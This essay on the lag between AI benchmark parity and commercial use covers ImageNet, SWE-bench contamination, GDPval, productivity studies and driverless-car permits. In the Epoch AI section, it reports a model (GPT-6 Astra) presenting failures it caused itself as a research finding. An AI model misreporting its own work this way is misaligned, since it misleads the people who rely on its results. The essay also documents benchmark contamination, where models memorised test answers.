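An AI system reaches benchmark parity when it matches a stated human score on a standard test. The deployment lag is the time from benchmark parity to commercial use at a stated scale, and it is negative if commercial use came first. Lags range from minus several years to more than a year, partly because people date parity and commercial use differently. Because lags vary so much between tasks, a forecaster can't simply wait for parity and add the usual delay.

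### How to measure the lag

Measuring the lag between matching humans on a benchmark and commercial use requires a test, a human score on it, a level of commercial use, and the dates on which AI reached each mark. Image classification shows how much the choices matter. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 percent, just below the human figure of 5.1 percent. Google Photos, which lets people search their pictures by what is in them, launched that May and had 200 million monthly users a year later. The lag was three months to the launch, 15 months to 200 million monthly users, and 27 months to 500 million users, which Google announced in May 2017.

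The start date depends just as much on what is counted, in this case whose score represents human performance. The human error rate of 5.1 percent came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, who labeled 1,500 images after practicing on others. A second person, who labeled 258, got 12 percent wrong. The winning program of 2013 did slightly better than that, so by the second person's score, parity came 15 months earlier. Depending on the start and end dates chosen, the lag for image classification is between 3 and 42 months. Even this range assumes that people use Google Photos for its image recognition and not just for storage.

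### Six cases

| Task | Test and human score | Parity | Level of use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | ImageNet, 5.1% errors | February 2015 | 200 million monthly users of Google Photos, May 2016 | 15 months |
| Transcribing conversation | Switchboard phone calls, 5.9% errors | October 2016 | Automatic captions open to all YouTube uploaders, March 2010 | −6 years 7 months |
| Translating Chinese news into English | Ratings of professional translations | March 2018 | 200 million monthly users of Google Translate, April 2012 | −5 years 11 months |
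| Using a desktop computer | OSWorld, 72.4% | December 2025 | First sale of OpenAI's Operator agent, January 2025 | −11 months |
| Fixing software issues | SWE-bench Verified, no measured human score | No date | $500 million annualized revenue for Claude Code, by September 2025 | Negative, if parity comes at all |
| Professional work products | GDPval, half of comparisons with an expert | December 2025 | 10% of US work hours assisted by generative AI | Still open |

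By 2017 the winning ImageNet program made errors on about 2 percent of images, and the organizers ended the contest. Microsoft made the other two early parity claims, for speech recognition and translation, which people had already been using for years. Google had offered online translation since 2006, and it had more than 500 million users two years before Microsoft's translation claim. Most of them probably wanted the gist of a web page or a menu, and a clumsy translation was good enough for that. YouTube's early captions were often badly wrong, but most videos would otherwise have had none.

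Coding assistants also reached commercial use before models did well on a benchmark of software problems. When researchers released the original SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model could fix about 2 percent of its problems. That same month, Microsoft reported more than a million paying users of GitHub Copilot. Suggesting the next few lines of code is much easier than fixing a reported problem without help, so SWE-bench tested the wrong task for forecasting Copilot's commercial use.

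For desktop computer use, the lag depends heavily on how much commercial use is required. OSWorld consists of 361 small jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its human score came from computer science students, and the best AI score passed it by 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI was already selling subscribers Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser. But businesses were still making little use of agents in 2026, so the lag to wide business use can't yet be measured. Developers have moved to a new version of the test, OSWorld 2.0, on which OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The best score on the original test at the end of 2025 was also 72.6 percent, but the two versions use different tasks.

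The figure in the last row would change sign with a lower threshold for commercial use, because generative AI already assisted about 4 percent of American work hours in late 2024, a year before AI matched humans on GDPval.

### Why parity can mislead

A parity result covers only the material in the test. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing programs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these photographs. Switchboard, the speech test, consists of recorded English phone calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic, which are easier to transcribe than a meeting in which six people interrupt one another.

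The human scores are open to dispute as well. Microsoft's transcribers made errors on 5.9 percent of the words in the Switchboard calls, and its system matched that rate. A few months later, IBM had the same calls transcribed more carefully and measured 5.1 percent. Microsoft's system didn't reach 5.1 percent until August 2017, so using IBM's measurement makes the parity date ten months later.

The translation result drew the sharpest criticism. Microsoft's raters had judged one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators whole articles, the translators preferred the human versions, probably because some errors, such as translating a name in two different ways, only become visible across sentences. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the Chinese test material had originally been written in English. Translated Chinese tends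 to be simpler and easier to turn back into English, and human translators did better than the machine on text first written in Chinese. If these critics are right, parity came after March 2018 and the lag is even more negative. Hundreds of millions of people already used online translation, so the findings had little bearing on whether it would be adopted.

Test scores also usually don't reflect how much harm an error does. Weeks after its launch, Google Photos labeled a picture of two Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by blocking the label. ImageNet's scoring would count that mislabeling as one error, the same as confusing two breeds of terrier.

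Newer benchmarks cover longer tasks, but these are still much tidier than real work. Epoch AI describes the machine learning problems in RE-Bench as clean, with good feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, with top scores bunched near the maximum, according to Sarma and colleagues. They add that researchers have documented contamination in widely used tests, meaning that a model has seen test questions or answers during training.

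### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having engineers pick 500 sound problems from the original SWE-bench. Each problem is a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. The change counts as a solution only if it passes tests that the model cannot see.

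In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one.

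They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. Most often the hidden tests required a detail that nobody could infer from the report. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features beyond those in the report. One problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the model received a description of only one.

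The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model found them hardest. The flawed problems number 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, so a model that had never seen the answers should score at most about 84 percent. This may explain why scores fell short of the 88 percent that respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. It also noted that the many models it had tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems. That is slightly above the 84 percent limit, perhaps by luck or perhaps because some models knew the answers.

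There is good evidence that models had seen the benchmark's problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the hidden tests required and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced the description and the exact fix. OpenAI sells coding tools and has an interest in which tests customers trust, but it found the first signs of contamination in its own models. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

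OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80 percent must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests so lax that they accept an incomplete fix.

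There is no usable date for AI reaching human parity at fixing software issues. A skilled engineer given the same report and graded by the same hidden tests could not score 100 percent, even though a person originally fixed every issue. A forecaster who waited for AI to score 100 percent before predicting sales would have failed to predict Claude Code's first billions of dollars in revenue.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

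OpenAI built another test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), to resemble paid work more closely. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's. The main score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties.

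The first results, from September 2025, were 47.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 38.8 percent for GPT-5 (Import AI, 2025). In December, GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. That is above the 50 percent usually taken as parity, but ties count in the AI's favor, so a model can pass 50 percent while losing more comparisons than it wins. For example, a model that won 35 percent of comparisons, tied 20 percent and lost 45 percent would score 55 percent. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1 percent, so it won more often than the experts did unless more than about 42 percent of the comparisons were ties.

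The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, is a much harder test. It uses whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. The Decoder counts 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

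When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, a model from mid-2026. Part of that rise came from a better setup, including a second agent that critiques the first one's work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, November 2026) cites Anthropic's figures of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

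GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval, but only 2.5 percent of its freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index were acceptable. Both benchmarks test paid work, but much of GDPval consists of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects require 3D modeling, video or audio software. A forecaster who measured the delay before commercial use from parity with humans on GDPval would have started counting in 2025. AI may not have reached parity yet on the Remote Labor Index, which has no agreed human score. The original freelancer's work passes by definition, but nobody has reported how often a second freelancer would match it.

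The freelance projects also allow a rough check on whether an agent would cost less than a freelancer. The average project was worth $600, and the Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, spending the full $150 every time would cost about $950 per acceptable project, more than a freelancer charges. At 41.3 percent, it would cost about $360. Most attempts stayed under the limit, but these figures leave out the cost of checking which projects are acceptable.

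Checking AI work takes considerable effort. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its ratings matched those of human evaluators on older models. The judge then reported an automation rate of 17.9 percent for GPT-5.5, while the human evaluators had found 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

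The length of a project was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which holds reasonably well for software. On the freelance projects, however, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took humans longer. Models can finish coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

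Employees often have to find out what the task is, and both tests leave out this important part of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) says that higher scores should go with greater usefulness, but points out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to GDPval's choice of fields, arguing that AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. Its rival test covers chip design, law, finance and other fields where customers might pay for the strongest models. That selection seems better suited to forecasting AI companies' revenue, and GDPval's to forecasting how widely people will use AI at work.

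### Trying to automate Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

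Hong and her colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every result. The models did well on clearly defined work and badly on work that required judgment. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. In November Hong tested newer models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and again none met the standard.

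The one exception was a basic charting task, which the researchers had dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, and the lag was a few months at most. Removing tasks once AI can do them will also keep AI looking unready on the remaining test, however much work the staff have already handed over to it.

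### Are lags getting shorter?

Epoch AI's chart suggests that the lag between matching humans on a benchmark and the first sale has become very short for many tasks done on a computer. It is often negative, meaning that the product is on sale before it matches humans. In 2015 an ImageNet result was a research paper, and engineers still had to build a product around the method. In 2026 customers can often use the model that passes a test the same day.

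It is much less clear whether the lag to widespread use has also shrunk. The table has only six cases, three of which depend on the same few companies' language models, and each case measures a different level of use. In two of the three early cases the lag is negative, because widespread use came about six years before the parity claim. A trend line through the table would therefore show lags getting longer, but mostly because of the choice of famous parity claims, which Microsoft made about technologies already in use.

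If researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one every two years, AI matches humans on the newest version later, so the measured lag between parity and commercial use shrinks even if businesses adopt AI no faster. Leaving out cases where AI has matched humans but is not yet in commercial use also makes the lag look shorter, much as ignoring forecasts that are still open skews the scoring of forecasts.

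The open row in the table is a better test, because the level of use it requires is set in advance. If the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach 10 percent in early 2028, a little over two years after parity on GDPval.

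## Complementary investment and the speed of integration

A model that matches experts on GDPval may be of little use to an insurance company if it cannot open the company's files and nobody there has time to check its work. Complementary investment is the spending on processes, training, data and equipment that a technology needs before it yields a return. A forecaster who considers only what AI can do, and not how much of this spending remains, will tend to predict deployment too early.

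### How factories switched to electricity

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power in his paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". Economists were puzzled at the time that computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900. By then, twenty years after Thomas Edison patented his light bulb, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

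A steam-powered factory usually had one huge engine. Belts carried its power to the machines, and owners built the factory on many floors around the engine, as History News Network describes. Machines stood where the belts could reach them, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth.

Early buyers of electric motors mostly kept this layout. In group drive, each motor turned a length of shafting that powered several machines. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work. The buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

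All this took decades. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) estimates that electric motors made up about 78 percent of factories' mechanical drive capacity in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that electricity's share was just over half in 1919. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturers' output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital they used. From 1919 to 1929 the difference was more than 5 percent a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

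David and Wright attribute much of the delay in factory electrification to old steam plants that still worked. Tearing them down did not pay, so many owners waited until the 1920s, when conditions favored building new factories. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced factories' own generators. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. David and Wright argue that electrification and the new labor market together produced the surge in productivity.

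So reorganizing factories accounts for only part of the 45 years. The history shows that a technology can work well long before it changes an industry, but it is weaker evidence for a fixed delay, such as the 20 years or more that Brooks expects for software.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this pattern into an economic model. Companies that adopt a technology such as AI also have to invent new processes, products and business models and train their staff. National statistics mostly overlook that work, even when it creates something valuable. An invented company with 100 employees, who produce $10 million of goods a year, shows what follows:

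1. The company assigns ten employees to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The statistics leave out the value of what the ten are building.
2. After a year the ten return to their usual jobs. With the new methods, the company produces $12 million, and measured productivity jumps by a third.
3. Part of that jump is a return on the earlier redesign, which nobody recorded as an investment. Productivity growth now looks too high, just as it looked too low the year before.

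Measured productivity dips and then climbs in a rough J shape. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the true level of US productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, which implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. The effect was strongest for software and continued decades after companies began to buy computers. For AI, it was small but growing as of 2018.

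In the J-curve model, while measured productivity is low, a company preparing for a large gain looks the same in the statistics as one wasting its money. Forecasters who expect AI to raise productivity can therefore cite the model to explain away a disappointing figure. This explanation is testable only if they also say what the companies are building and when it should start to raise productivity.

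### When only part of a job speeds up

Suppose that AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

With s at 0.3 and k at 10, a job that took 100 hours takes 70 + 3 = 73, which is 1.37 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would take 70 hours, which is 1.43 times as fast. Better models help little at this point unless they can take on more of the job. Raising s to 0.6 while k stays at 10 cuts the job to 46 hours, which is 2.17 times as fast.

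The formula leaves out any new work that AI creates. If someone has to spend 20 hours checking the output, the total rises from 73 hours to 93, and most of the gain is lost. With 27 hours of checking, AI saves no time at all.

A person who sees AI write code ten times as fast and expects ten times as much software overpredicts in this way. Two studies from 2026 show how large the mistake can be.

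### More code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's internal data to find when each developer started using AI tools. Because many of the other developers might have been using AI privately, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

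The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. Developers who adopted all three increased their activity by very different amounts at each stage of the work:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
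| Pull requests (finished changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the reviewing and release preparation that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so more of one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple version of their model that gives both inputs equal weight, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

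Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a project that publishes a new version every month could put twice as many features into each one without changing the count. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use. But the team found a similar pattern in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. These apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

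*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single mid-sized software firm, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within twelve months, and the firm paid for AI tools without a spending limit.

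The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers at the firm in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

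A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, but most of the gain came over the following months. Developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the firm shifted much of the reviewing to AI. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, though this measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

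AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in the firm's code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Electric motors also brought the largest gains in new factories. The researchers caution that the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Ten months is much shorter than the decades that factories needed. But the firm was about as favorable a setting for AI as researchers could find, and He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound. They also counted pull requests, which are in the middle of the table above. If the firm's releases lagged behind its pull requests as they did on GitHub, its customers noticed much less than a doubling.

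### Products that needed little new investment

Although complementary investment takes a long time, ChatGPT could reach 1.2 billion weekly users in four years because other companies had already paid for most of what it needed. People opened it in a web browser on computers and phones they already owned, and OpenAI could charge subscribers through existing card networks. By contrast, a household that wanted electric light in 1900 needed wiring and a power station close enough to connect to.

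The speed of adoption also depended on who had to agree. A factory worker could not install an electric motor without the owner's approval, but an office worker can ask a chatbot to improve an email without telling anyone. Millions of people can decide to do that on the same day, whereas a company that wants AI to answer its customers may need months of meetings between its lawyers, managers and technical staff.

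Finally, copying software costs almost nothing, while every additional driverless taxi requires another car. But running AI costs money. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

Coding tools had a further advantage because programmers already kept their work in systems that record every change and can undo it, and many already had colleagues review changes before accepting them. These safeguards, built to catch human mistakes, also catch some of AI's. Driverless taxis can reuse roads, phones and card payments, but each new city also needs cars, charging depots and detailed maps.

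This helps explain why forecasters underpredicted spending on AI and overpredicted its measured benefits. Subscribing to a chatbot or a coding tool requires little beyond what people already have, but getting more finished work out of it may require a company to reorganize. But existing infrastructure doesn't guarantee success, since the new apps that almost nobody used were available on the same phones and through the same app stores.

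### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known case for slow diffusion. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI normal in the way electricity and the internet are, so they accept that it could transform society. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own.

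They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of short reviews by legal scholars, uses legal research as an example. A new language model is an invention, a research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Laboratories can speed up invention without making law firms change any faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor have refined their position as models improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), they turned to the profession in which AI had advanced furthest. They describe much knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone will not overcome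 the other two layers' resistance to compression. In the bottleneck formula, k can grow very large while s stays well below 1.

Narayanan (2026) wrote in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Even then, he does not expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organizations will set the pace of change. They also announce a research organization whose work will include measuring progress toward self-improvement.

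### Can agents do the integration themselves?

Critics reply that history may be a poor guide here. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. A more specific objection is that electric motors could not redesign the factories around them, whereas a capable AI agent could do much of the equivalent work by rewriting a company's old software, connecting its databases, drafting new procedures and training the staff. Complementary investment would still be necessary, but AI would supply it, and s would rise along with k.

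Large software rewrites from 2026 are the best evidence for this objection. Replacing old software is a slow and expensive part of adopting new technology, and companies often put it off for years. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The AI cost about $120,000. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

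These projects removed much of the delay caused by old software. But a rewrite has an unusually clear goal: the new program should do what the old one did, and engineers can compare the two. Nobody outside the engineering team has to work differently afterward. A hospital that wants AI to schedule its operations has no finished version to copy, and its surgeons and nurses would have to agree on a new routine.

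The use of AI reviewers at the firm that He and colleagues studied also supports the critics. Code review seems to belong to the delivering layer of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, yet within months of the June 2025 order to double output, AI was reviewing a larger share of pull requests than people were. Besides better models, this required managers to decide which changes could go ahead without a person looking at them, but they did so in less than a year.

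The GitHub study suggests that agents could not yet handle the integration. If they could, their effect should be largest at the last stage, releases. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 percent and agents working alongside the programmer by about 20 percent. Compounded, those gains account for the full increase of about 30 percent, which suggests that the most independent agents added little or nothing to releases, although they did add commits. But both studies stop in the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Repeating He and colleagues' comparison would be a useful test, because agents that can modernize old software should shrink the difference between old and new repositories.

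Some complements are outside a company's control. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. An agent can help design a trial and fill in the forms, but it cannot approve the drug. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether the trials themselves could be made faster.

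## Regulation, permits and liability

Driverless cars, like new drugs, need official permission, and the car industry has often blamed missed dates on the lack of it. Agrawal and colleagues report that many people in the industry saw regulation as the largest barrier to mass deployment. Some places regulated driverless cars far more strictly than others, so that explanation can be tested.

### How California grants permission

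A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. The current steps come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*:

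| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Test drives with a person ready to take over | Application to the DMV |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test drives with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and a safety case |
| Deployment | DMV | Driving outside a test program | Another 50,000 test miles, driverless, and a safety case |
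| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free passenger rides | DMV driverless testing permit and a passenger safety plan |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid passenger rides | DMV deployment permit and a passenger safety plan |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company's way of running it are safe. The DMV can ask outside experts to review it.

The mileage requirement is easy to meet, since twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. It is also weak evidence of safety. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the car fails less than once in about 17,000 miles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no other state requires a set number of miles, and cites research that it would take hundreds of millions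 of miles to demonstrate safety through driving alone. California adopted the requirement only in April 2026, so it can't explain the missed dates of the 2010s.

The order in which the state opened these steps mattered more. Its rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014, and the DMV could issue driverless permits from April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The CPUC allowed free rides in test cars from May 2018 but did not create a permit for paid driverless rides until November 2020. Until then, no company could legally sell such a ride in California, however good its cars were. Cruise received the first such permit in June 2022, and Waymo got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023.

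Requiring approval from two agencies can also add delay. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California in 2025, but the CPUC did not approve it until August 2026, at least seven months later (Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). This may have delayed Waymo's service by less than that, because the company said it would not open all the new areas immediately.

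### Cruise loses its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of this from another agency and received the rest of the footage on October 13. Cruise told Bloomberg News that it had shown the full video several times. A law firm hired by Cruise to review the matter later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what it showed.

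On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately, after finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's passenger permit.

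The CPUC had approved Cruise's paid service in San Francisco only 11 weeks before the suspension. Cruise then stopped its driverless taxis across the United States, as *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* describes, although California had no authority elsewhere. General Motors decided to stop funding the taxi business 14 months later. The suspension probably hastened that decision, but Cruise was already expensive, having spent $1.4 billion in 2023 before the suspension.

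### The 2026 freeway ban

The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, or how many it runs, without stopping the rest of its service. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, where the company had begun offering public rides a year earlier.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that two incidents prompted the ban. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo had paused freeway rides that month, and its June recall report described more than a dozen entries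 into closed freeway work zones.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no jurisdiction. It continued to serve city streets and to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

This setback came partly from regulation and partly from the cars themselves, which had repeatedly driven into work zones. Waymo's low injury rate is an average over all its driving, while the regulator was concerned with one kind of situation where the cars kept failing. Still, a January forecast that Californians would be riding driverless taxis on freeways at the end of 2026 now looks likely to be wrong, even though the service was already open when the forecast was made.

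### Were permissive places on time?

Driverless cars were late even in Arizona, where the rules were light, which suggests that regulation did not cause most of the delay. Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to support testing in 2015, and an order in March 2018 explicitly covered cars without a driver. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, more than two and a half years later.

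Google promised self-driving cars before 2017. Driverless taxis reached Phoenix 45 months after that deadline, and Waymo's paid rides reached San Francisco 79 months after it. The 34-month difference is a rough upper limit on how long California's rules delayed Waymo in San Francisco, assuming that regulation did not slow it down in Phoenix. The rules probably caused a shorter delay than that, because San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive. Even in Arizona, which had few rules, the delay was more than half as long as in San Francisco.

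Texas is stronger evidence against blaming regulation. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars on its roads without a special state permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. Yet both Cruise and Waymo charged for driverless rides in San Francisco before they did so in Austin. Tesla could also have legally launched the driverless taxis it promised for 2020 in Texas, but it missed that date by years there too. Texas passed a law requiring state authorization long after the promised dates.

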